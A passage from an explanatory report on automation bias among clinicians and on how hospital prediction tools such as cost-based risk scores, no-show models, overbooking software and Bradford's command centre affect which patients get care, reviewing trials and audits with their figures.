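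It is less clear how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the researchers did not compare these results with reading without AI, a limitation they acknowledged, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. Dratsch's results are consistent with effects of different sizes. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 65% of the mammograms correctly on their own, a wrong suggestion lowered their accuracy by 45 percentage points and a right one raised it by 15. If they would have rated only 50% correctly, the loss and the gain were both about 30 points.

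A smaller experiment on omission errors did include unaided reading. Ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eye movements. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. The AI changed how they looked at the images only when its prompts were wrong.

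The study had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong. Even so, its result is probably more relevant to patient access than Dratsch's. A discharge team that works down a list of high-risk patients could look less carefully at patients who are not on it, just as the readers missed cancers that had no prompt.

### Planted errors in a language model's advice

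Physicians may be better protected against wrong advice if they know how AI fails and can choose whether to consult it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who could choose whether to consult the AI. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically.

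Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model. The recommendations were unaltered for 22 of the physicians, but for the other 22 the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

The trial scored physicians' reasoning and proposed next steps as well as their final diagnosis. According to its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians had to name three possible diagnoses, give findings for and against them, choose the most likely one and propose up to three next steps. Each plausible diagnosis earned one point. Evidence, the final choice and next steps each earned one point for a partly correct or reasonable answer and two for a fully correct one. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received which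 advice, and converted the points for each case to a percentage.

Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The planted errors also lowered the accuracy of the physicians' first-choice diagnosis from 90.5% to 76.1%.

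These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, each planted error lowered the average score on its case by about 28 points. That is a large loss for physicians who had recently learned to look for such errors. Qazi and colleagues had no untrained group, however, and untrained physicians might have lost even more, so the result doesn't show that the training was useless.

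### Whether the source of the advice matters

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu reply that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. A physician who reads a mistaken note from a senior colleague may also look for evidence that supports it. If so, Qazi's trial shows the harm of bad advice, and "automation bias" is a misleading name for that harm.

The trial could not settle this because both groups received advice from a language model. To separate the explanations, researchers would need another group that received the same wrong text but believed a human specialist had written it. They would also need a group with no advice, to show how much of the gap came from harm by the wrong advice and how much from help by the right advice. Suppose physicians score 80% with no advice and 66% with wrong advice from an AI. If they score 75% when the same wrong advice appears to come from a specialist,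 nine of the 14 points lost are specific to automation. If they score 66%, none are.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which researchers attributed the same wrong advice either to an AI or to a human expert. Physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount either way. This supports Zwaan and her co-authors, at least for a single session with written cases.

This result doesn't refute the attention account, which concerns what happens as people get used to a system. A physician who sees six cases in 75 minutes has no time to form the habit of not checking. People could form the same habit with a reliable colleague, but no colleague advises every shift at every site. If a human expert misjudges Thursday's admissions, the error affects one bed meeting, whereas a fault in a national forecasting model could mislead managers at many hospitals on the same day. Wrong software may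 therefore be a greater danger to a hospital than a wrong colleague, even if staff trust both equally.

The right remedy depends on why people follow the software. If they think machines are objective, teaching them otherwise could help. If they follow any advice they can't easily check, hospitals need to make checking easier, and should worry about the experienced site manager's hunches as well as the dashboard.

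### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Cases of automation bias are hard to count because people can also follow wrong advice for good reasons. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem. Its experiment is also the closest of these diagnostic experiments to forecasting, because participants had to estimate a number.

The participants were 28 pathology experts, over half with more than 15 years of experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later they repeated the task with predictions from a working AI system, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers scored each estimate by whether it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. If a sample has too few tumour cells, the test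 can miss a mutation.

Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias when an expert who had been on the correct side without the AI followed it to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), within the 6% to 11% range they cite from earlier medical studies. In another 29 cases, the AI moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one.

The AI therefore did slightly more harm than good in the 67 cases where experts switched sides to agree with it. Yet it reduced the experts' average error from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0. A hospital forecast could similarly make managers' estimates of demand more accurate on average and still lead to more wrong decisions about whether to open an extra ward, if most of the improvement comes on days when demand is far from the threshold for opening one.

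The 7% figure is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If the AI was on the wrong side for five of the 20 images, for example, there were at most 140 correct estimates for it to overturn, and it overturned at least 27% of them. But experts who estimate the same image twice will sometimes change sides without any help. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how many of the 38 changes were of this kind.

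Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the pull that a piece of information exerts on a later judgement. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − own estimate) / (advice − own estimate).

An expert who estimates 20% alone, sees an AI prediction of 40% and settles on 30% has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. In a statistical model of all the estimates, the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own estimate a weight of 0.55.

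A weight of 0.44 isn't necessarily a bias. If two estimates are right on average and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of

σ²(own) / (σ²(own) + σ²(advice)),

where σ is the standard deviation of each one's errors. When both are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. Now suppose the true figure in the example is 22%. The expert was on the correct side of 25% with her own estimate of 20%, and moved to the wrong side by averaging it with the AI's 40%. Rosbach's count would include her as a case of automation bias, even though she used the best available rule and was unlucky.

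Better evidence of a problem is that the experts moved towards even the AI's poor predictions, though less than towards its good ones. They evidently recognised some of the poor predictions but could not fully disregard them.

Time pressure made the experts rely on the AI more. When they had ten seconds per image, their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. They made 19 wrong switches with the time limit and 19 without it. The average error in those cases was larger under time pressure (27.8 points against 19.4), but with so few cases and such varied errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

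The experts also rated their confidence at 3.64 out of 5 with the AI, compared with 3.30 without it. Some of the increase was justified because they had become more accurate. But they tended to be more confident in assisted estimates when they had relied more on the AI, so hospitals should not treat a manager's confidence as a sign that she has checked the forecast.

### Advice that people ignore or follow selectively

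Clinicians may also reject good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases using conventional resources, with or without GPT-4, a now outdated language model. Physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions, but the researchers did not test these explanations.

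The pathologists in Rosbach's study were also reluctant to accept predictions that contradicted their first estimate, whether or not the predictions were right. On the simulated labour ward, nurses and doctors rejected good suggestions about as often as they accepted bad ones. A hospital that responds to automation bias by telling staff to be sceptical could therefore lose as much when they ignore good advice as it gains when they catch bad advice.

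People may also follow advice selectively, accepting it when it fits what they already believe. Public administration scholars Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. In their first experiment, participants in the Netherlands saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

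A second experiment repeated this result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again regardless of whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. But when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, they did not find this selective adherence. They suggest that a recent scandal over discriminatory algorithms in childcare benefits had made officials more alert to the problem. Selective adherence may therefore occur in hospitals, but nobody should assume so without testing for it.

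Dutch police officers showed a related pattern when using a mock crime-prediction system. In *‘Just like I thought’*, the officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not change their trust. Relying on intuition can help officers catch faulty recommendations if their intuition is good, but it also lets prejudiced officers ignore fair ones.

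Selective adherence would be hard to see in a hospital's records. A discharge team might follow a low risk score for patients whom staff find difficult but override the same score for polite patients with anxious families, and its average override rate could still look reasonable. A manager under pressure to save money could likewise accept forecasts of quiet days and question forecasts of busy ones, which would leave the hospital short of staff even if both kinds of forecast were equally accurate.

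### From test cases to staffing decisions

Like the labour-ward simulation, these experiments used far more wrong advice than a hospital would tolerate. The advice was wrong in 30% of Dratsch's test cases, and in half of the cases for physicians who received planted errors in Pakistan. If the attention account is right, staff will catch a smaller share of a better tool's errors. Suppose staff catch 55% of errors when 30 forecasts in 100 are bad, but only 10% when three in 100 are. They would then miss 13 or 14 bad forecasts with the first tool and about three with the second, so the better tool is still much safer. The danger is that a reliable tool suddenly gets worse, for example at the start of an epidemic, while staff still check it as little as they did in quiet months.

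Researchers can check a tumour estimate against a count of the cells, but staffing decisions have no such answer key. Researchers could still measure reliance by asking managers to write down their own estimate of demand before they see the forecast, and then the number they plan for. If a manager's own estimates have a standard error of 9 admissions and the tool's have one of 6, she should give the tool a weight of 81 / (81 + 36), or 0.69. A manager who gives it 0.4 relies on it too little, and one who gives it 0.95 relies on it too much. (The calculation again assumes unrelated errors. In practice, the manager and the tool both know last month's admissions, so their errors will overlap and researchers would have to estimate by how much.)

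Staffing decisions also involve more people, whereas the clinicians in these experiments worked alone. A ward sister at a bed meeting may know that three of tomorrow's planned discharges have been cancelled, and she can correct the forecast if somebody asks her. But people at a meeting can also assume that somebody else has checked the number. Parasuraman and Manzey found that teams are susceptible to automation bias too, which is a reason not to count on the meeting as a safeguard.

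Managers see the same tool every day, which should help them learn when it tends to fail, whereas the physicians in Pakistan saw only six cases. This experience teaches managers about the forecast but not about how the plans they rejected would have worked. Feedback is even poorer for lists of patients. If the software wrongly ranks a woman as low risk and the team never calls her, the team may learn of the mistake only if she comes back, and she may go to a different hospital.

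## Audits of which patients the data leaves out

Researchers can audit hospital records for patients whom a tool wrongly ranked low by comparing its past scores with something it did not predict, such as how ill each patient turned out to be. The audits and trials described here concern who gets extra nursing, who shares a double-booked appointment and who gets a reminder call. Most come from the United States and deal with scores for individual patients, and few observed the staff who used the scores.

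### Two clinics with equal need

Suppose a manager has 17 staff to divide between two clinics, each serving an area where 100 people need care. All 100 people reach clinic A, but only 70 reach clinic B because of poor bus services and a lack of interpreters. If the manager divides the staff in proportion to attendance, A gets 10 and B gets 7. There are then 10 people in need per worker in A's area and about 14.3 in B's.

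The problem would not show up in the attendance data. A model could predict attendance of 100 and 70 exactly, and a dashboard would show ten patients per worker at both clinics, which looks fair. Attendance is a proxy target here, a measurable quantity that the model predicts in place of need. The gap can also grow. If crowding at clinic B deters another ten people, the same rule gives B only 6.4 staff the next year, even though the model still predicts attendance accurately.

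Splitting the staff equally, with 8.5 at each clinic, helps only if the extra staff at B can reach the missing 30 people, for instance by opening in the evening or visiting people at home. If attendance doesn't change, each worker would see about eight patients at B and twelve at A. The manager therefore needs to know why people stay away. She also needs an estimate of need that doesn't depend on who already gets care, such as one from a household survey. A disease register is less suitable because it lists only people a doctor has diagnosed.

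### A care programme that selected patients by cost

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found the same problem in a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management". Such programs give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments.

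The audit covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Each year, the algorithm calculated every patient's risk score from their insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. The gap appeared in test results and blood pressure readings as well as in the diagnoses doctors recorded. These measurements showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

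The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year without using race, and was about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and specialist care, though more emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, discrimination, and mistrust of the health system. An accurate prediction of cost will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill white one.

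To estimate the effect on access, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the proportion of Black patients in the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%. No working tool could match this, because the researchers used illnesses recorded in the year that the score was meant to predict. For a more realistic test, they trained three new models, each with a different target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

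| Target | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the model's target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the selected group, but that group accounted for about a quarter less of total spending. The new target is plainly better for managing illness but worse for saving money. Saving money was part of the programme's purpose, and Obermeyer and his co-authors call the manufacturer's choice of cost as the target reasonable.

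The manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a prediction target that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. According to Undark, a spokesperson for Optum, the manufacturer, disputed the researchers' published analysis.

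The audit's patient data are more than ten years old, and the manufacturer planned to improve the target in a later version, so the audit can't show how today's tool behaves. It may also have underestimated the original problem. Everyone in the sample had insurance and a primary care doctor, so the audit missed people who lacked either one. And if doctors diagnosed Black patients' illnesses less often, the true gap in chronic conditions was larger than 26%.

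*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits Obermeyer's case to examine how a model's inputs, as well as its target, affect which patients it selects. Suppose two equally ill patients live five miles and fifty miles from the nearest specialist. The more distant patient will probably make fewer visits, so adding distance to the model improves its predictions of cost, but it also moves her down the list. Adding data can therefore improve a model's predictions of a proxy such as cost while making it worse at identifying patients who need care.

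### Unequal errors

A model can also have the right target but make larger errors for some groups. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* cites research in which models that predict deaths in intensive care, psychiatric readmissions and asthma attacks all performed worse for people of lower socioeconomic status. It also notes that there is no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether models in use are biased.

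Overall accuracy can hide errors that affect particular groups of patients. *Prediction without intervention* (Flagel, 2026) describes a heart-disease score that underestimated the risk of poorer adults. Adding socioeconomic status corrected the underestimate and moved 15% of the poorer adults into a higher treatment category, but it did not improve how well the score separated high-risk from low-risk people overall. A hospital that looked only at overall performance would have seen no reason to make the change.

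A model that is equally accurate for every group can still affect the groups differently. Medical Economics (2025) reports that a model for predicting missed appointments showed no significant performance bias by sex, race or ethnicity. Suppose a clinic has a similar model that gives every patient either a 40% or a 10% chance of missing an appointment, and flags those with 40%. Both probabilities are correct for both groups below.

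| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged patients | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged patients who attend | 30 | 12 |
| Unflagged patients who attend | 45 | 72 |
| Proportion of attending patients who had a flag | 40% | 14% |

The model is well calibrated, since 40% of flagged patients in each group miss their appointments. But among patients who will attend, those in group 1 are almost three times as likely to be flagged. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, describe a different standard, equalised odds, under which people with the same true outcome get the same prediction equally often in every group. They note that many such standards can't hold at the same time. When one group misses more appointments than another, a useful model generally can't satisfy both calibration and equalised odds.

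Groups differ in how often they miss appointments, partly because of the same barriers that keep people from clinic B. *Personal, health system, and geosocial disparities in appointment nonadherence* found that, after adjustment for other factors, ethnic minority patients at family medicine clinics in Pennsylvania had 24% to 65% higher odds of missing an appointment than white patients. Patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, had 64% higher odds than those with commercial insurance. English speakers had 13% lower odds than other patients. A model that learns from such records will tend to flag poorer and minority patients, even without data on income or ethnicity, because past missed appointments partly reflect both.

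The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the clinic does with it. If staff call flagged patients, a patient who would have come anyway spends a few minutes on the phone. If they book someone else into her slot, she may spend an extra hour in the waiting room.

### Double-booking

Clinics have good reason to overbook, because another patient could have used an empty slot. *Preventing patient absenteeism* estimated from past records that predictive overbooking could have raised the use of US veterans' clinics from 62% to 97% of capacity with only rare overcrowding.

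The clinic uses predictions to decide which slots to double-book. If two patients each have a 10% chance of missing their appointment, and their decisions are unrelated, both will turn up 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). If each has a 40% chance, both will turn up 36% of the time. The software therefore reduces crowding by double-booking the patients most likely to miss their appointments. But this also concentrates the remaining delays on patients who were rated likely to miss their appointments but came.

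Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied this effect with data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely to miss appointments. Scheduling software of this kind usually looks for the timetable with the lowest total cost:

cost = a × patients' waiting time + b × staff overtime + c × staff idle time,

where a, b and c are weights that reflect how much the clinic cares about each. The researchers found that state-of-the-art scheduling would make Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients.

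Their solution changes the first term so that the software minimises the waiting time of the racial group predicted to wait longest, rather than that of all patients. The software can then no longer improve the total by making one group wait. This removed the racial gap and kept the schedules about as efficient overall. Methods that ignored race did not achieve both fairness and efficiency. The results come from modelled schedules, and a clinic using this method would have to use each patient's race when booking, which it may be unwilling or legally unable to do.

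The health system of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) considered using a model from Epic, its records supplier, to predict missed appointments. The model's inputs included ethnicity, religion, financial class and body mass index. According to *Root of Some Health Disparities May be Buried in Technology* (Mace, 2021), UCSF built a model without these inputs that performed about as well. That model still used patients' history of missed appointments, which UCSF's doctors recognised as an indirect source of bias. UCSF therefore decided against overbooking and used the predictions only to help patients attend, for example with reminders or a ride. Missed appointments fell by an average of 9% in a pilot across 12 departments, but Flagel notes that this was a comparison with the previous year, without a control group.

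Overbooking can also improve access if patients have a choice. In *Predictive model-based interventions to reduce outpatient no-shows*, Oikonomidi, Norman and colleagues review an endoscopy trial that used predicted absences to create "fast track" appointments. Patients could come within two weeks instead of waiting over 30 days, but had no exact time and might face a long wait at the clinic. The odds of accepting were about twice as high for African American patients as for white patients. Clinics ran about half an hour longer on days with these appointments. Patients who accepted took on the risk of a long wait in exchange for an earlier appointment, whereas in ordinary double-booking a patient may have to wait without gaining anything and without knowing that someone else has her slot.

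### Calls, texts and transport

Several randomised trials used similar predictions to offer help. The table shows the percentage of appointments that flagged patients missed.

| Setting | Help for flagged patients | Missed with help | Missed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US primary care | Reminder call | 22.8% | 29.2% |
| MetroHealth, internal medicine | Call, with transport or a remote appointment if needed | 33% | 36% |
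| US cancer clinics | Up to two calls from a patient navigator | 7.2% | 13.1% |
| US primary care and mental health | One extra text message | 10.2–10.6% | 11.4% |
| Zurich, MRI scans | One attempted call | 21.9% | 22.0% |

In a trial at MetroHealth, which serves many low-income patients in Cleveland, schedulers phoned a random selection of patients with at least a 15% predicted chance of missing an appointment. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023), schedulers offered transport or a remote appointment to patients who mentioned a barrier to attending. Among Black patients, missed appointments fell from 42% to 36%, a drop of six percentage points and twice the overall reduction. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the study, said that minority patients were more likely to answer the phone.

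According to Flagel, the MetroHealth researchers had checked beforehand that the model was calibrated for both Black and white patients. That was sensible, but calibration alone did not narrow the gap. Of the flagged patients who were not called, 64% came anyway. If MetroHealth had used the same scores to double-book flagged patients instead of calling them, many of those who came would have waited longer. The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the transport and how much from the call, because the same group received both.

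The Zurich trial found no benefit, and *From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert et al., 2026) describes several possible reasons. The model was only moderately accurate. Given one patient who missed an appointment and one who attended, it initially assigned the higher risk to the patient who missed it 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 61% during a 13-month live test. One of the model's best predictors was a missing reason for the appointment, and such gaps in the records had become much less common.

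Staff in Zurich also failed to reach 42% of the patients they rang and did not try again. Patients who answered missed 18.4% of their appointments, compared with 26.7% for those who didn't answer. The calls may not have caused this difference, because the two groups together missed 21.9%, almost exactly the same as the control group. Reliable patients may have been more likely to answer the phone.

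But the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. A standard calculation from its figures gives a 95% confidence interval from about 6 percentage points fewer missed appointments to 6 points more. MetroHealth's overall reduction of 3 points is well within that range, so the two trials may not disagree.

Fewer missed appointments don't always mean more patients see a doctor. Oikonomidi and colleagues found that targeted calls cut missed appointments by a median of 39% across three trials. But in the trial that gave the best evidence on attendance, the calls probably did not increase it, presumably because some patients cancelled or rescheduled instead. Early cancellation lets the clinic see somebody else, but the patient who cancelled still hasn't received care. A hospital that wants to improve access should therefore count completed appointments as well as missed ones.

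Help can also miss the patients who most need it. In the cancer clinics, the navigator's calls had a statistically significant effect for English speakers but not for speakers of other languages, although the navigator also spoke Spanish. The effect was significant for white and African American patients, but not for Hispanic patients, Asian patients, or patients on Medicaid. Some of these groups may have been too small to show a real effect, so the calls did not necessarily fail, but a hospital would still want to check whether they help these patients before relying on them.

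Patients whom the model doesn't flag get no help. Alananzeh, Khabaz and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows*, built a model whose highest-risk 20% of appointments included about 60% of all missed appointments. This helps a small team of callers focus its effort, but a clinic calling only that 20% would never contact the patients behind the other 40% of missed appointments.

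### Who benefits from a call

The patients most likely to miss an appointment aren't always the ones a call would help most. Suppose a call lowers one patient's chance of missing an appointment from 60% to 57%, and another's from 30% to 15%. A list ranked by risk puts the first patient higher, but 100 calls to patients like her would prevent three missed appointments, while 100 calls to patients like the second would prevent 15. McMahon and colleagues suggest predicting both a patient's risk and how much a call would reduce it.

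Flagel describes a maternal health programme in India that did something similar. Software chose which women should get a call from health workers each week, based on estimates of how much earlier calls had helped. In a field study with 23,003 participants, about 30% fewer women stopped engaging with the programme than in the control group. But this approach could also reduce access for some patients. If a patient responds poorly because no caller speaks her language, the software will learn to stop calling her, even though the hospital should have found an interpreter.

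Asking why patients miss appointments may be more useful. *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments* reports a survey of 186 patients who had missed one. The most common reason, given by 22%, was not knowing about the appointment. In 11 New York community clinics, *Nudging New York* found that the strongest predictor of a missed appointment was whether the clinic had assigned the patient to a provider with a regular list of patients. The next strongest was how far ahead the clinic had booked the appointment. The clinic controls both factors, but a no-show score presents them as the patient's risk.

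Some ways of reducing missed appointments need no prediction. Flagel cites a randomised study in 14 Israeli hospitals that compared different wordings of a text reminder. Patients who received the best version missed 14.2% of appointments, compared with 21.1% for the standard one. That reduction of about 7 percentage points is larger than in any of the targeted trials above. Neither Flagel nor Oikonomidi found a trial that directly compared targeted reminders with reminders for everyone, so it remains unclear how much the prediction adds.

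### Compared with doctors, lotteries and queues

A biased tool may still be fairer than the method it replaces. In Obermeyer's sample, a lottery would have given Black patients about 12% of the places in the care programme, matching their share of the records. The cost-based algorithm identified a group that was 17.7% Black, which was still a smaller share than Black patients' health justified.

Obermeyer and his colleagues also compared the patients who joined the programme, about 1.3% of the sample, with the patients that several simple rules would have chosen. For most patients, enrolment depended largely on how doctors responded to the scores.

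| How the hospital fills the places | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Lottery among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Most predicted conditions overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Doctors could see more than the score, but the patients who enrolled were no sicker by this measure than patients drawn at random from the same score bands. The small difference in the proportion of Black patients could easily be due to chance. A model that predicted illness would have found far more patients with several chronic conditions.

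This result suggests that human review is a weak safeguard, but the comparison may be unfair to the doctors. The simulated rules ignored many practical obstacles, such as patients who declined to join. Doctors may also have chosen the patients they thought would benefit, who aren't necessarily those with the most illnesses. The audit did not include doctors who worked without the scores, so it can't show whether the algorithm made doctors' choices better or worse.

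First-come booking is harder to audit because it produces no scores, but it leaves people out too. It favours patients who can phone when the lines open and who speak the receptionist's language. Samorani's 30% gap is between Black patients and others booked under the same software. A clinic would also need to measure the gap under its old booking rules to find out whether the software made booking less fair.

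### Doctors' reliance on the scores

An audit can show what a tool predicts, which patients it is wrong about and who would move up the list if it predicted something else. These findings don't depend on whether staff trust the tool. The hospital in Obermeyer's audit automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile, so the racial gap at that stage would have existed even if every doctor had distrusted the software.

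Below that threshold, the doctors' part in the outcome is harder to interpret. The enrolled patients looked much like a random draw from each score band, as they would have if the doctors had shown automation bias by following the scores uncritically. But the result could have been similar without automation bias. The doctors may have ignored the scores and relied on the same records of past care, which also understate Black patients' illness, or they may have chosen carefully but had their sickest patients turn the programme down.

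A hospital could separate these explanations by hiding the scores from a random selection of doctors and comparing the patients they enrol with those enrolled by doctors who see the scores. It could also compare patients just above and just below the threshold at the 55th percentile, who are almost equally ill, because the software prompts doctors to consider only those above it. A jump in enrolment at the threshold would show that the prompt influences doctors. To show that doctors rely on the prompt too much, the hospital would also need to find that they were passing over patients who would have benefited more.

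The same problem arises with missed appointments. Flagel cites a large US health system that scored every appointment for the risk of a no-show but let each department decide how to respond, and the responses varied. An audit of the scores would produce the same result for every department, even if one phoned flagged patients and another did nothing.

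## Observation of dashboards and alerts in working hospitals

Two English cases give fairly direct evidence on allocation dashboards. In Bradford, researchers observed staff who run a hospital from a room of screens. In the other case, NHS England reported shorter delays at hospitals that adopted OPTICA, a discharge-planning tool, while an independent charity found no measurable improvement. Both tools mainly show current information, so these cases are better evidence of false confidence in a tool's benefit than of reliance on wrong predictions. Alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, make predictions, but about individual patients rather than beds or rotas.

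### Bradford's command centre

Bradford Royal Infirmary, an 800-bed hospital in northern England, opened its command centre in November 2019. Up to 30 managers and support staff sit in one room, each with a phone and a computer, facing eight large screens. The screens show free capacity, the state of the emergency department, patient transfers, discharge tasks and patients who are getting worse. Software in such centres often also raises alerts about safety problems or bottlenecks. Some alerts follow simple rules and others use machine learning, which is why people describe the centres as AI.

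*Implementing an artificial intelligence command centre in the NHS* (Johnson, McCrorie and colleagues, 2024) compared the Bradford hospital with Huddersfield Royal Infirmary, which is 15 miles away and also serves deprived areas. The researchers observed the command centre for 72 hours over nine months and interviewed 15 staff in Bradford and four in Huddersfield. They also analysed anonymised patient records from January 2018 to August 2021.

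Staff felt that the centre gave them better control of the hospital, and many thought it had been invaluable during the pandemic. Johnson and colleagues report that staff emphasised that the benefits came from how they had adapted to the technology, not from the technology itself. Another hospital could therefore buy the same technology without getting the same benefits.

Staff compared several sources instead of simply trusting the screens, because records were often late or incomplete and the systems sometimes disagreed with what front-line staff reported. This is the opposite of automation bias, though staff might check less if the data improved. The researchers did not count how often anyone acted on a wrong figure or missed a problem that the screens didn't show.

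The centre also caused friction with the wards. Front-line staff felt monitored and feared unwelcome interventions from the central team. Wards regarded some of the problems the centre could see as their own to solve. Suppose a bed looks empty on the screen, but the ward sister is holding it for a patient still in surgery. If the central team gives the bed away, she has a reason to record the next empty bed an hour late, and the dashboard becomes less accurate because of how managers used it. Johnson's team linked this friction to difficulty in keeping records up to date, though they don't describe a case like this one. Patients supported the centre but worried that individual needs might get lost to "the system".

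### Waiting times in Bradford

A companion analysis, *The impact of hospital command centre on patient flow and data quality* (Mebrahtu, McInerney and colleagues, 2023), tested whether patients moved through the hospital faster. It covered 203,807 inpatients and 197,084 A&E visits.

The researchers used an interrupted time series. This method estimates the level and trend of a measure before a change, extends them forward, and asks whether the later figures depart from that path. In outline:

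expected value = starting level + trend × time + effect of each phase + season + pandemic.

They divided the change into four successive phases: a programme to improve patient flow, the introduction of the screens, the activation of the centre, and training and remote access across the hospital. The table shows the estimated change in each phase compared with the period before the first.

| Measure | Patient-flow programme | Screens introduced | Centre activated | Hospital-wide training |
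|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of stay after emergency admission | −8.8 hours | −8.9 hours | −1.7 hours | −0.5 hours |
| A&E arrival to treatment | −8 minutes | −13 minutes | −11 minutes | +62 minutes |
| A&E arrival to seeing a clinician | −10 minutes | −9 minutes | −4 minutes | +1 minute |
| Records with no treatment date | +3 points | +10 points | +22 points | +2 points |
| Records with no date for seeing a clinician | −2 points | −1 point | 0 points | +17 points |

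Only five of these 20 changes were statistically significant. Two were improvements in the time to see a clinician, both before the centre was active. The other three were the longer wait for treatment in the last phase and the two large increases in missing dates. After activation, the average recorded time from arrival at A&E to assessment fell by about 10 minutes, but the average time from treatment to the end of the consultation rose by 53 minutes.

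Length of stay did not change significantly after activation, but the study can't rule out a useful reduction or an increase. The 95% confidence interval runs from 10.3 hours shorter to 6.9 hours longer. Before the pandemic, the average emergency stay was usually between 70 and 90 hours. Cutting an 80-hour stay by 10 hours would free one in eight of the beds that these patients occupy.

Missing treatment dates can also distort average waits. Across the study, 43% of A&E records had no treatment date, and between August and December 2020 the figure rose above 75%. Average waits in those months therefore describe a minority of patients, who may not be typical. For example, if half of patients wait two hours and half wait four, the true average is three hours. If staff record treatment for 80% of the quick cases and 40% of the slow ones, the recorded average is 2 hours 40 minutes. If they then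 start recording 80% of both, the recorded average rises by 20 minutes to three hours, even though actual waits have not changed.

### What the Bradford study could not separate

COVID-19 arrived a few months after the centre opened. The statistical model includes terms for the pandemic and its peaks, but there was very little data from the command centre operating in normal times. Johnson and colleagues also found lower mortality and fewer readmissions in Bradford, but they caution against drawing conclusions from figures collected during a pandemic.

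Comparing Bradford with Huddersfield could understate the command centre's effect. The pandemic struck both hospitals, and Huddersfield staff visited Bradford and copied parts of the centre for their own pandemic response. If the centre saved Bradford ten minutes per patient and the copied parts saved Huddersfield six, the difference between the hospitals would be only four minutes. The researchers learned of the copying late in the study and couldn't explore it in detail.

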